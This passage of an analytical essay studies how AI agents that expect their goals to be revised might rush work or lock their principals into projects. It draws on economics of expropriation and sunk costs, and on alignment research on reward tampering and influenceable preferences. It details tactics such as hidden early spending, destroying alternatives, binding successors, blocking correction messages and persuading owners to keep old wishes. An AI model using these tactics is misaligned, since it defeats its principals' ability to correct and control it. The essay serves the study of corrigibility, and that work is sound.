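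Other landowners have done the same. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) estimates that the prospect of habitat protection brought land development forward by about a year. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report that North Carolina landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual area of wetland within a few months in 1999, after the state proposed stricter rules.

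### Work that needs equipment first

Some jobs go quickly only after an upfront investment, which a high revision rate discourages. Suppose a machine saves the archive agent work worth *y* a week for as long as its instruction stands. If the work goes on indefinitely, the machine is worth *y*/ρ. That is 10*y* when ρ is 0.1 but only 2*y* when ρ is 0.5, so an agent that would have invested 5*y* in the machine at the lower rate won't at the higher one. Agents in the toy-world simulation passed up investments before an update to their reward function for the same reason. An agent at risk of revision may therefore work harder with worse tools, and could be faster or slower overall.

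Economists have long studied this question in the case of oil. In 1975 Ngo Van Long analysed an owner whose reserves the state may nationalise at an unknown time, and concluded that the risk leads the owner to extract faster. *Rapacious Oil Exploration in face of Regime Switches* (van der Ploeg, 2017) builds on that model. In one example, the interest rate is 4 per cent, and a new government that would take 40 per cent of oil revenue from then on may arrive at a constant rate of 10 per cent a year. The owner pumps 13 per cent of the remaining reserves each year, compared with 8 per cent without the risk. Once the tax arrives, the rate drops back to 8 per cent because the owner no longer faces that risk. If ten years pass without a tax, the owner facing the risk is pumping less oil than an owner without it would, because so much less is left.

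The amount the owner would keep after the change limits how much they rush. With a 40 per cent tax, the pumping rate rises only to about 22 per cent, even if the tax is extremely likely. With full compensation, the owner does not rush at all. Van der Ploeg also finds that the risk reduces spending on exploration, which leaves a smaller stock to drain at the faster rate.

That model assumes that pumping costs nothing once the owner has found the oil. Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, drop that assumption and let production depend on pumps, processing equipment and pipelines. A higher risk of losing the field then gives the owner a reason to pump at once with the equipment already in place, but also a reason not to buy more.

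To find out which effect is larger, they built an index of how secure ownership is in each country and compared it with the country's use of oil and forests. The index was based on type of government and events such as revolutions and purges, with each factor weighted by how strongly it correlated with national investment. An increase of one standard deviation in security was associated with 46 per cent more drilling and 25 per cent more production from known reserves. Risk therefore seems to slow the oil industry down, contrary to Long's prediction. But felling trees takes little equipment, and countries with less secure ownership lost forest faster.

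The oil result comes almost entirely from comparing countries, which may also differ in other ways. When Bohn and Deacon looked at changes over time within 25 countries, they found a significant effect in only seven. In four of them production rose with security, but in Iran, Iraq and Oman it rose with risk. Those three had low and unusually changeable security. This fits the idea that a sudden increase in risk makes owners pump faster until the lack of investment reduces their output, so Long's prediction may hold over months but not over decades.

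Most jobs people now give software agents are probably more like felling than drilling. The archive agent already has its shredder, and a lack of investment wouldn't slow it much over a week. On a year-long project, the balance could be different.

### Where agents differ from officials and landowners

An oil company loses money when the state takes its field, whatever the state's reasons, whereas an agent's loss from a revision depends on its goal. Suppose that, whenever a revision comes, the agent expects the new instruction to be worth a fraction *k* of what it still expected from the old one. Its combined rate is then

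ρ = *r* + *h*(1 − *k*).

With an impatience of 0.1 and a revision rate of 0.4, the best speed is 1.97 when *k* is zero, as before, and 1.31 when *k* is 0.75. When *k* is one, the agent returns to its ordinary speed of 0.95, as the fully compensated oil owner does. If it expects to do better under the revised instruction than under the present one, it works more slowly than 0.95. The same owner, revising just as often, can therefore make one agent speed up and another slow down.

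Officials and landowners also bear at least part of the cost of their own haste. A software agent may be able to run more copies of itself at its owner's expense, and the owner bears the consequences of its mistakes. If the agent's goal includes only a tenth of the cost, so that *c* is 1 instead of 10, its speed at ρ = 0.5 rises from 1.97 to 6.8, and it does not give up on the job until ρ reaches 36.8.

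The model also treats the revision rate as fixed, but in practice haste may change it. An owner who hears the shredder may call her lawyer that afternoon. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to work at an ordinary pace, or to hurry only where she wouldn't notice, and neither would look to her like hurrying.

The agent also needs an estimate of *h*. Federal officials know when their money lapses, and a forest owner can find out how many woodpeckers live nearby. But an agent told on Monday to clear an archive can base its estimate on little except how the archive's owner, or owners in general, have acted before.

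## Making it costly to turn back

An agent that cannot finish before its principal changes her mind may still get its way. If the agent has done enough of the work by the time she reconsiders, she may decide for herself that continuing is better than stopping, and so never give an order that the agent would have to resist.

Suppose the owner of the archive, now that the room is empty, tells an agent to have it converted into a showroom. The work costs $100,000, and she expects the showroom to be worth $150,000. Partway through, she learns that few customers will come and that it will be worth only $80,000. If she had known this at the start, she would never have ordered the work. But if the agent has already spent $50,000, that money is a sunk cost, and a rational principal ignores it. She compares the $50,000 she still has to pay with the $80,000 she will get, and tells the agent to carry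 on.

Once the agent has spent *S*, finishing brings her

80 − (100 − *S*) = *S* − 20.

If she has no other use for the room, she prefers to finish once the agent has spent more than 20. If she has a new plan, such as letting the room to a neighbour for a profit of 15, she must gain more than 15 by finishing, so she prefers to finish only once the agent has spent more than 35.

| Spent so far | Still to pay | Gain from finishing | Gain from letting the room | Her choice | Loss compared with never starting |
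|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −20 | 15 | let | 0 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 15 | let | 20 |
| 30 | 70 | 10 | 15 | let | 30 |
| 35 | 65 | 15 | 15 | either | 35 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 15 | finish | 35 |
| 90 | 10 | 70 | 15 | finish | 35 |

Her loss grows with the spending until both reach 35. Beyond that point she finishes the project, so her loss stays at 35: she pays 100 for a showroom worth 80 and gives up an alternative worth 15. If a project costs *C* and is worth *V*, and her best alternative is worth *A*, then *C* − *V* + *A* is both the spending needed to lock her in and the most she can lose. A worse project therefore takes more spending to lock in, but costs her more if the agent succeeds.

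Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, built a theory of bank lending on the same comparison. A bank that has already lent 1 to a slow project will lend another 1 if that gets it back 1.5, although it would not have lent 2 at the start for the same return.

### Why early spending pays

An agent doesn't need to hurry as much to lock in a project as to finish it. If the agent spends 10 a week and the revision rate is 0.1 a week, then before a revision arrives it has a 37 per cent chance of completing the showroom, but a 70 per cent chance of spending more than 35, the point of lock-in.

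An agent can make its owner more likely to continue a project by paying some bills early. Suppose she reviews the project after three weeks. If the agent has spent evenly, it has spent 30 and she cancels. If it has brought forward a bill for 6, it has spent 36 and she continues. The total cost of the work is the same, but she loses 35 instead of 30. This works best if she doesn't see the payments, since otherwise she could hold the review earlier. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes a nuclear industry executive who hoped to get new plants under construction before the movement against them noticed. By the time opponents challenged the licence, he said, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

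Spending that the owner can see may have the opposite effect, because she may take a large early bill as a sign of more to come. In the model in *Reputation and Contractual Performance in Long-Term Projects* (Lewis 1986), contractors work hard at first to keep costs down, since that makes the sponsor more likely to continue. *Cost Overruns in Long Term Projects* analyses a sponsor who cannot commit in advance to what she will pay for each task, and finds that the cost per task rises as the project nears completion. An agent whose owner reads the bills therefore wants to make a lot of progress early on while spending little. A rational owner decides by how much is left to pay, so an agent that has spent 40 but made only 30 worth of progress has not locked her in.

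The money must also be unrecoverable. If the owner can get back half of what the agent has spent, the agent has to spend 70 before she prefers to finish. If she can get back 65 per cent, the agent cannot lock her in before the work is complete. An agent seeking lock-in would therefore order fitted cabinets rather than free-standing ones. The OECD calls spending on equipment with only one use "dedicated" investment, and gives fishing fleets as the usual example.

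Besides lowering the remaining cost, an agent can create lock-in by destroying the principal's alternatives, getting other people to rely on the work, exploiting her reluctance to waste what she has already spent, or leaving obligations for her successor.

### Destroyed alternatives

The owner's plan to let the room raises the lock-in point from 20 to 35. If the agent has the builders knock down a wall in the first week, and the neighbour no longer wants the room, the point falls back to 20. If abandoning the work would also leave her with a repair bill of 10, the point falls to 10. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reprints a newspaper column in which Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, recommended something similar. Discussing a bus terminal that was about $300 million over budget, Brown wrote that the idea is to start digging and make the hole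 so big that there is "no alternative to coming up with the money to fill it in".

Environmental economists have worked out what a principal loses when someone closes off an alternative before she knows its value. The idea comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and from work Claude Henry published the same year. Suppose developing a valley now brings in 3 this year and 10 next year, but nobody can restore it afterwards. Leaving it wild brings in nothing this year, and next year the wild valley will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances.

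On present knowledge, developing now is best because it yields 13, compared with 10 for developing next year and an average of 9 for never developing. But if the owner will learn the valley's value before next year, waiting is worth 14, because she can leave the valley undeveloped if it turns out to be worth 18 and develop it to get 10 if not. Without the chance to learn, waiting would be worth only 10. The gain of 4 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

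The 4 overstates what she loses if an agent develops the valley without waiting, because she also gets the early income. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the quasi-option value from the option value used in investment theory. The latter measures the net value of preservation, which here is 14 − 13, or 1. This is her average loss from developing without waiting: she loses 5 if the wild valley turns out to be valuable and gains 3 if it doesn't.

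*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning more justifies caution in more cases than economists generally recognise, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. In any case, the option to decide later belongs to the principal, so an agent that cares only about developing valleys loses nothing by destroying that option.

### Other people's reliance

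Third parties who have adapted to a project will press for it to continue. In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995) model a firm that can operate in either of two sectors, one of which the government may subsidise. Suppose that with the subsidy the firm earns 10 more a year in the favoured sector, and that moving between sectors costs 4. Before moving, the firm would pay up to 6 for a year's subsidy, which is the extra 10 minus the cost of moving. After moving, it would pay up to 14, because without the subsidy it would lose the extra 10 and pay another 4 to move back.

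The firm obtains the subsidy by offering a politician a contribution, and he requires less once the firm has moved. Ending the subsidy would then force a costly move, so keeping it does less net harm to the economy. Suppose the subsidy costs citizens 26 a year and is worth 6 to the firm before it moves and 14 afterwards. The net loss is 20 before the move and 12 afterwards. If the politician will sacrifice 2 of public wealth for 1 of his own, he requires a contribution of 10 before the move and 6 afterwards. The contribution is therefore worth paying only after the firm has moved, so the government subsidises the sector in the second year only if it did so in the first.

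The showroom agent could announce an opening date, leading a supplier to print catalogues and two sales staff to leave their old jobs. The supplier and staff would then argue for keeping the showroom, so the agent wouldn't have to. If the owner counts 12 of the losses they would suffer from a cancellation as her own, the lock-in point falls from 35 to 23.

This method probably works less well against a single owner than against a government. Coate and Morris assume that the citizens who pay for the subsidy cannot organise against it, and say their theory depends critically on this assumption. The showroom's owner both pays for it and decides whether to continue, so the supplier's losses give her a reason to continue only if she cares about them or is liable for them.

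### The principal's own sunk-cost bias

So far the owner has ignored sunk costs, but many people don't. Arkes and Blumer tested this at a university theatre by randomly charging season-ticket buyers the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five. This is a good test because everyone held the same tickets, but it included only 54 people, and the early differences were significant only on one-tailed tests.

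Arkes and Blumer got a more dramatic result when they asked students to imagine running an aircraft project that was 90 per cent complete when a rival brought out a better plane. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last million dollars to finish it. When the company had spent nothing yet, only 10 of 60 would have spent a million on such a plane. But the million completes a ten-million-dollar plane in the first story and pays for a whole plane, presumably a cheaper one, in the second, so an owner without any bias might finish the first and refuse the second. To address this, Arkes and Blumer raised the price of the unstarted plane to ten million. Again 10 of 60 said yes, but they now had ten times as much left to pay. Neither comparison fully separates the bias from an ordinary response to a low remaining cost.

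Another of their experiments has a different weakness. Students imagined that they had paid for two ski trips on the same weekend, and 33 of 61 chose the $100 trip over a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more. When the trip was a free prize, 44 of 86 still chose the one worth $100, so the price itself may have attracted students even when they had not paid it. In a further test, about a third of students chose the more expensive trip, whether or not they had taken an economics course.

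Later replications support the bias, though not consistently. Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated an earlier study that had found sunk time to have a weaker effect than sunk money. With 821 Americans, they confirmed that the two effects differ. They did not confirm the study's other claim, that people respond more to sunk time when helped to account for it as they would for money. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* reran three 1996 studies on people's wish to avoid waste and replicated two. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) found that when continuing required a lot more effort, people who had already put in more effort were more likely to continue.

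A principal who gives weight to sunk costs is easier to lock in. If the owner counts each dollar already spent as an extra 40 cents in favor of continuing, she finishes once the agent has spent 25 instead of 35. Wasted spending also helps the agent, because she counts even money that brought the showroom no closer to completion. An agent that wanted to exploit this would remind her of the invoices more than the hours. Language models may share this bias (discussed below), which would matter where one model supervises another.

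### Obligations left to a successor

The person who reconsiders a project may not be the one who ordered it. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, consider a government that wants low public spending and knows that its successor will want more. By cutting taxes and borrowing, it leaves the successor with interest to pay and less to spend on services. This makes the tax system inefficient, with taxes too low now and too high later. A "stubborn" government, one that cares more about the level of spending than about this inefficiency, borrows more than it would if it expected to stay in office. Spending ends up between the levels the two governments would each have chosen.

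A government that wants high spending has the opposite incentive, so it raises taxes and pays off debt to leave its thriftier successor with more money to spend. In a rival model by Alesina and Tabellini, two governments disagree about what to buy rather than how much to spend, and both borrow. A government that favours defence can spend the borrowed money on defence and leave its successor to repay it with money that would have gone to welfare.

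Pettersson Lidbom (1997), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, tested the two models on 277 Swedish municipalities over seven elections between 1976 and 1994. He estimated that right-wing governments certain of defeat would hold 15 per cent more debt than if they were certain of staying in power, while left-wing ones would hold 11 per cent less. These estimates support Persson and Svensson's model. He could not observe how likely each government thought it was to lose, so his main estimates relied on how often power had changed hands in each municipality. That measure is misleading if politically unstable municipalities borrow differently for other reasons. Four earlier studies, using American or international data, found no systematic evidence that governments use debt in this way.

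The archive agent that expects a technician to change its goal is much like an outgoing government, except that its successor is itself with a new goal. It could sign a five-year shredding contract with a heavy exit fee, which would still bind the firm after the agent's goal changed to preserving paper. Less obviously, an agent might leave its successor extra resources because it expects them to go to something it favours, as the behaviour of the Swedish left suggests.

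### Two Dutch railways

In *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure*, Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010) examined two rail projects for lock-in: the Betuweroute, a 160-kilometre freight line from the port of Rotterdam, and HSL-South, the Dutch part of a high-speed line to Paris. The government formally decided to build both lines in 1996, but Cantarelli and colleagues argue that it had passed the point of no return in 1992, when it began the official planning procedure. An official inquiry concluded that using this procedure made the freight line harder to reverse, "exactly as the Cabinet had intended".

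The freight line eventually cost €4.66 billion, 12.7 per cent above the 1996 estimate and 64.6 per cent above the 1992 estimate. HSL-South cost €7.17 billion, 110 per cent above its 1996 estimate and 404 per cent above its 1992 estimate. These figures imply that between 1992 and 1996 the estimated cost rose by about 46 per cent for the freight line and about 140 per cent for HSL-South, but the government went ahead with both.

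Three factors seem to explain this. The Netherlands had signed agreements with neighbouring countries, officials had never fully examined alternatives to the freight line, such as expanding transport on inland waterways, and politicians who had defended the line in public feared losing credibility if they changed their minds. A low remaining cost cannot explain it, because construction had not begun.

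The evidence that lock-in caused the decisions is weaker than the evidence that costs rose. Cantarelli and colleagues searched two completed projects for signs of lock-in but did not compare them with any that a government had dropped. Ministers who simply wanted the railways might have acted in much the same way. Cantarelli and colleagues also write that the decision to build could still be reconsidered before construction started, which is hard to reconcile with a point of no return in 1992.

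### When the principal sees it coming

A principal who expects lock-in can refuse to start. Suppose the owner knows that the showroom may be worth 80 instead of 150, and that she could let the room for 15. If the showroom is worth 150, she is 35 better off than if she had let the room. If it is worth 80 and the agent has locked her in by the time she finds out, she is 35 worse off. She should therefore refuse if the chance that it is worth 80 is above 50 per cent. If she will find out when the agent has spent only 10, she can stop and lose only 10, so the project is worth starting at any chance below 78 per cent. Between 50 and 78 per cent, she refuses because of lock-in a project that both she and the agent would otherwise have wanted to try.

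Coate and Morris find the same effect in government. Policymakers may decline to introduce a policy that would benefit everyone in the short run, because they rightly expect it to outlast its usefulness.

Monitoring can make such projects worthwhile. If the chance of bad news is 40 per cent, an early review is worth up to 10 to the owner, because it reduces the loss in the bad case from 35 to 10. She could also cap the agent's spending at 30 until she has approved more. That works as long as the lock-in point stays at 35, but the agent may be able to lower it to 20 by driving away the neighbour. The cap therefore has to be below the lowest lock-in point the agent can bring about.

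Threatening to cancel is less reliable, since carrying out the threat hurts the principal too. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, people with slow, unprofitable projects apply for loans because they know the bank will rescue them with a second loan. A bank can avoid this by having too little money for a second loan. Another bank would then have to lend the rest and take part of the proceeds, which gives the first bank less reason to supervise the project. If weaker supervision reduces the return on a second loan of 1 to only 0.9, nobody makes that loan, and people with such projects stop applying. But slow projects that would have been very profitable also lose their funding. Dewatripont and Maskin also find that a lender who counts the borrower's benefit as well as its own profit refinances bad projects more readily, so a considerate principal is easier to lock in.

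In *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns*, Feng, Taylor and colleagues (2021) study a contractor who alone can see when a project suffers a setback. If the deadline is fixed, a late setback makes finishing on time impossible, so the contractor has no reason to keep working. If extensions are unlimited, he can report setbacks forever and never work. Under the best contract, the sponsor responds to a late setback by either cancelling or extending at random, with odds fixed in advance. But when the time comes, she would always rather extend. If she cannot bind herself to the odds, she does best to allow more time from the start, even though the project is now worth less to her.

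Sponsors sometimes cancel projects after spending enormous sums. Work on the V.C. Summer nuclear plant in South Carolina ended in 2017 at a cost of $9 billion, and the FBI abandoned a case-file system in 2005 after spending $170 million. Both projects had suffered serious setbacks. A rational sponsor would cancel if the setbacks had raised the remaining cost faster than the spending reduced it.

A principal who hires many agents has a further reason to cancel, because doing so may deter other agents from lock-in. If the agent has spent 40, cancelling the showroom costs the owner 5, since finishing would bring her 20 and letting the room brings 15. Losing that 5 is worthwhile if cancelling has more than a one-in-seven chance of preventing another loss of 35. But cancelling deters only agents that know about it, and a new copy of a software agent may not know what happened to the last one.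 Promises that remove the agent's motive for lock-in, discussed below, avoid some of these difficulties.

### Deliberate lock-in and ordinary commitment

Every project involves some commitment. Builders want deposits, foundations come before walls, and suppliers won't invest in a customer who might leave. Cantarelli and colleagues separate intentional from unintentional lock-in, and note that early commitment can help, for instance by shortening procedures. The showroom agent may therefore have spent 36 by the third week because that was the cheapest way to build.

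A commitment is ordinary if the principal would have made it herself, knowing how likely she was to change her mind. Suppose a non-refundable order saves her 3 if the work goes ahead and costs her 20 if it doesn't. The order is worth placing if the chance that she cancels is below about 13 per cent. An agent that places it when it believes the chance is 30 per cent is making a commitment she would not have made. Its motive is clearer still if it chooses non-refundable terms when refundable ones cost the same. As with hurrying, the best evidence of motive is whether the agent chooses differently when it believes she cannot cancel.

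Evidence from large projects weakens an agent's claim that it locks its principal in for her own good. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that people underestimate both the difficulties of such projects and their own ability to overcome them, so ignorance leads them to start projects they are later glad to have. Flyvbjerg replies that Hirschman studied only about 11 projects and admitted to emphasising unexpected successes. In larger samples, people tend to underestimate costs and also overestimate benefits. On average, rail projects cost 44.7 per cent more than planned and attract 51.4 per cent less traffic.

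Flyvbjerg adds that sponsors who choose the projects that look best on paper will tend to choose those with the most exaggerated forecasts, which he calls "survival of the unfittest". The same could happen to an owner who picks among several agents' proposals and learns the true cost only after she is locked in.

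## Whose wishes count when preferences are expected to change

The showroom agent had a goal that its owner did not share. But an agent can also lock its principal into a decision out of loyalty to the wishes she had when she gave the order, if it expects her to abandon them. Whether that loyalty is misplaced depends on whether the agent should serve her earlier wishes or her later ones. Philosophers have asked a similar question about people who make plans for their own later lives.

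### The nobleman and his wife

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a "corrupted later self". In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke the document.

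Someone who has received a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit thinks the wife may reasonably believe that her husband cannot release her, because she made the promise to a young man who in a sense no longer exists. In his view, the ties between people and their later selves, such as memories and character traits, weaken over time, and a large enough change can be a little like a death.

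Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses this view to argue against the nobleman. If one self cannot make commitments for another, the young man had no right to sign away land that only his later self would own. The wife changes too, so after twenty years she may no longer be bound by her younger self's promise. And the husband still has many of his old memories and projects, so he presumably keeps some of his right to release her. Beck shows that the case is much harder than Parfit suggests, but does not settle what the wife should do.

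Korsgaard gives a different reply to Parfit in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*. She argues that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as the same agent over time, even if no deep fact makes them identical to their later selves. Her argument could support either side in the nobleman's case. The middle-aged man has to live with the result, which is a reason to let him decide, but nobody could carry out a long plan if every later self were free to drop it.

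One compromise gives every self some weight. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues that a person should choose the option with the highest weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. In a later summary, Pettigrew compares a person to a corporate body whose members have different values. Selves whose values are closer to the present self's get more weight.

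Pettigrew gives the example of Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. He should commit, because his values in retirement will differ greatly from his present ones and so get little weight. If he were going to want the money for his children even more strongly, his future values would differ more from his present ones and get even less weight.

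That may be a good rule for a man deciding about his own pension, but it would be a bad one for an agent that works for somebody else. It would give the least weight to the revisions that depart furthest from the original instruction, including those a principal makes after discovering that the whole job was a mistake. The nobleman also asked his wife to resist him, which few principals ask of an agent. An agent that holds its principal to her original instruction out of loyalty is therefore protecting her earlier self in a way she never requested.

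### Three ways of scoring a season of fruit

Suppose a café owner tells an agent on Monday to buy a box of apples every week for a ten-week season. There is an 80 per cent chance that on Tuesday she will decide she wants oranges instead for the rest of the season. A box of the fruit she wants is worth 10 to her after she has paid for it, and a box of the other fruit loses her 2. The agent can buy one box each week, starting on Monday, or order all ten boxes of apples on Monday. The season's order costs an extra 5 and allows no refund, so the only reason to choose it is that she cannot undo it.

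As before, *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, here counted in weeks. If *θ*ₜ stands for what the owner wants in that week, and *R*(*s*; *θ*) for the value of a state judged by those wishes, the agent could maximise the expected sum of any of these:

- *R*(*s*ₜ; *θ*₀), which judges every week by what she wants today
- *R*(*s*ₜ; *θ*ₜ), which judges each week by what she wants in that week
- *R*(*s*ₜ; *θ*_T), which judges every week by what she wants at the end, in week *T*

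An agent that judges each week by its principal's wishes at the time buys week by week. She then gets what she wants every time, which is worth 100. Ordering for the whole season would be worth only 8.6, because she would probably have nine boxes of apples she no longer wanted.

An agent that judges the whole season by her final wishes also buys week by week, but it starts with oranges. Starting with oranges scores 97.6, whereas obeying her on Monday and buying apples first would score 90.4. This agent also hurries, but to carry out the expected instruction rather than to escape it. If the supplier paid 5 for signing a season's order for oranges, the agent would sign on Monday whenever the chance of her changing her mind was above about 95 per cent.

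For an agent that judges everything by Monday's wishes, the best choice depends on who will choose the fruit from Tuesday onwards.

### Agents that plan around their own change of goal

If the agent will obey the owner on Tuesday, a change in her wishes also changes the agent's goal, and the agent itself will buy oranges. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes agents that consider such a change when they plan from agents that ignore it. Both kinds judge the future by their current reward function, and both adopt a new one when it arrives. An agent that considers the change plans around it, as the archive agent did before the technician's visit, while one that ignores it resembles the government office with its solar-panel subsidies.

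Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small grid world, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake when the agent passes by. A considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks, because after a correction it would stop gathering them. An ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it ends up gathering diamonds.

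They show that, under certain assumptions, the only reason a considering agent has to influence its reward function is to preserve it. When the agent cannot preserve it, the same calculation leads it to hurry. By Monday's wishes, the season's order is worth 95 and buying week by week is worth only 13.6, because the agent expects to be buying oranges soon. So it signs the order, and would sign it at any chance of revision above about 4.6 per cent. If it could block the owner's message on Tuesday for less than 5, it would do that instead, because it could then buy apples all season without paying for the order.

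An ignoring agent assumes it will still be buying apples in week ten. It therefore values buying week by week at 100, sees no reason to pay 5 for the order, and buys oranges when its principal asks for them on Tuesday.

An agent that will never accept a new instruction makes the same calculation on Monday and also buys a single box of apples. It doesn't need to hurry, because it will keep buying apples whatever its principal says. An agent that doesn't hurry may therefore be either easy or impossible to correct.

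| How the agent plans | Value of season's order | Value of buying weekly | On Monday | If she asks for oranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Monday's wishes, considering its change of goal | 95 | 13.6 | signs the order | nine boxes of apples still come |
| By Monday's wishes, ignoring its change of goal | 95 | 100 | buys one box of apples | buys oranges |
| By Monday's wishes, refusing new instructions | 95 | 100 | buys one box of apples | goes on buying apples |
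| By her wishes at each time | 8.6 | 100 | buys one box of apples | buys oranges |
| By her final wishes | −1 | 97.6 | buys one box of oranges | buys oranges |

Pettigrew's method averages the owner's Monday and Tuesday wishes, giving some weight to each. If she is certain to change her mind, the agent signs the order when Tuesday's wishes get less than about 48 per cent of the weight.

Ignoring the change prevents an agent from using its forecast against the owner, but also from using it on her behalf. Suppose the supplier, instead of charging 5 for the season's order, pays 5 on signing. An agent that ignores the change values the order at 105 and signs it, although it could have predicted that she would probably regret it. An agent that judged each week by her wishes in that week would sign only if the chance of a change was below about 4.6 per cent.

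Everitt and colleagues recognise this drawback. They note that agents that plan for several possible future reward functions may be more careful about side effects. Some designs achieve this by treating the principal's instructions as evidence about a fixed preference (discussed below). An ignoring agent also does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents, such as a corrupted update. Which kind of agent is better depends on whether it matters more to guard against accidents or to let the user make changes.

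The result for ignoring agents assumes that the reward function does not itself affect the world. If other people can see an agent's goal and respond to it, even an ignoring agent may have an incentive to change the goal, for instance to convince them that it will cooperate. A fruit supplier that gave discounts to committed apple buyers could create such an incentive.

Whether an agent ignores or considers an expected change in preferences may depend on how it is trained. Q-learning, a common training method, values an action by assuming that the agent will act optimally afterwards, while the related method SARSA uses what the agent actually does next. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce ignoring agents and that some variants of SARSA may produce considering ones. If so, developers could unintentionally create or remove an incentive to hurry when they choose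 a training method. The methods discussed below for making an agent indifferent to interruption also build on the idea of planning as if no change were coming.

### When the agent can change what she wants

So far the owner's wishes have changed by themselves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study agents that can change them. In their model, *θ* is a person's "cognitive state", which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. When the agent takes action *a*, the world and the person move to new states with probability

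*P*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*).

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and these functions may assign different rewards to the same action. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best under every reward function the person might come to have. Someone must then decide whose evaluation counts before the mathematics can determine what the agent should do.

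In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. By his present values, seeing the first has a reward of -100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one then has a reward of 100. An agent that judges each moment by Bob's wishes at the time will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the change would raise long-run average reward by enough, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause it.

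The café agent can do the same. Suppose the supplier pays 5 for signing the season's order, and the agent can talk the owner out of oranges at no cost. Signing the order and then persuading her is worth 105, compared with 100 for buying whatever she asks for. So the agent that looked best in the table now commits her to apples and makes sure she keeps wanting them, which means she will be satisfied every week. The agent also has a reason to persuade her early, because the sooner she changes her mind, the more boxes it benefits from.

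Judging the agent by her final wishes gives it even more room to influence her, because her original wishes no longer count. The agent could order a season of apples and persuade her to like apples, or do the same with oranges, and would score 105 either way.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems resemble these cases. Training a recommender system on clicks rewards it for giving users what they want at each moment. The usual way of training language models on human feedback comes closer to rewarding final wishes, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Both comparisons rely on simplifications.

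An agent judged by a person's initial wishes can still have a reason to influence them, which can lead to what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the agent will keep him one, and will convert him back if he loses interest. Judging by initial wishes can also push people away from those wishes. In another of their examples, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he tried it. An agent that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he hates it.

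Carroll and colleagues compare five other notions of what an aligned agent should maximise, and each can be applied to the café. An agent could judge by the wishes she would have had if it had done nothing. It then gains nothing by persuading her, but the formula averages over what she might have wanted, so from the second week the agent buys oranges even if she still wants apples. Alternatively, developers could forbid the agent from having any influence on how her wishes change, and let it serve them as they arise. That gives the right result here, but only because buying apples on Monday does not affect what she wants on Tuesday. If receiving a box of apples put her off them, the agent could not deliver it. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy this rule allows is to do nothing.

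A myopic agent considers only the present step, so it cannot plan a long campaign of persuasion. It still signs the season's order for a payment of 5, because all the unwanted apples arrive later. Carroll and colleagues give the similar example of clickbait, which attracts attention at once but loses trust later. The opposite approach is to choose one set of wishes as correct and serve it throughout, such as what the owner would want after a month of trying both fruits. But somebody has to make that choice, and the agent may then overrule what the owner says.

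Under the most cautious of the eight notions, a policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might come to have. A policy that passes is still ruled out if another is better according to some of these reward functions and no worse according to the rest. The season's order fails, because someone who wants oranges would value it at −25. Buying what she asks for passes, with an expected value of 13.6 for a taste for apples and 66.4 for a taste for oranges. But buying five boxes of each fruit without listening to her would also pass, since it would be worth 40 for either taste. The test therefore rules out this lock-in without requiring the agent to take instructions. It can also leave the agent unable to do anything useful when the possible wishes differ enough, as in Bob's case.

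Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions of alignment they compare either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. They assume throughout that the agent knows how a person's wishes will change, so better forecasts alone would not solve the problem.

### Why a newer command replaces an older one

Developers could avoid some of these difficulties by building an agent that follows commands instead of maximising satisfaction. If the owner asks for apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday, a corrigible agent should buy oranges on Tuesday, though it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

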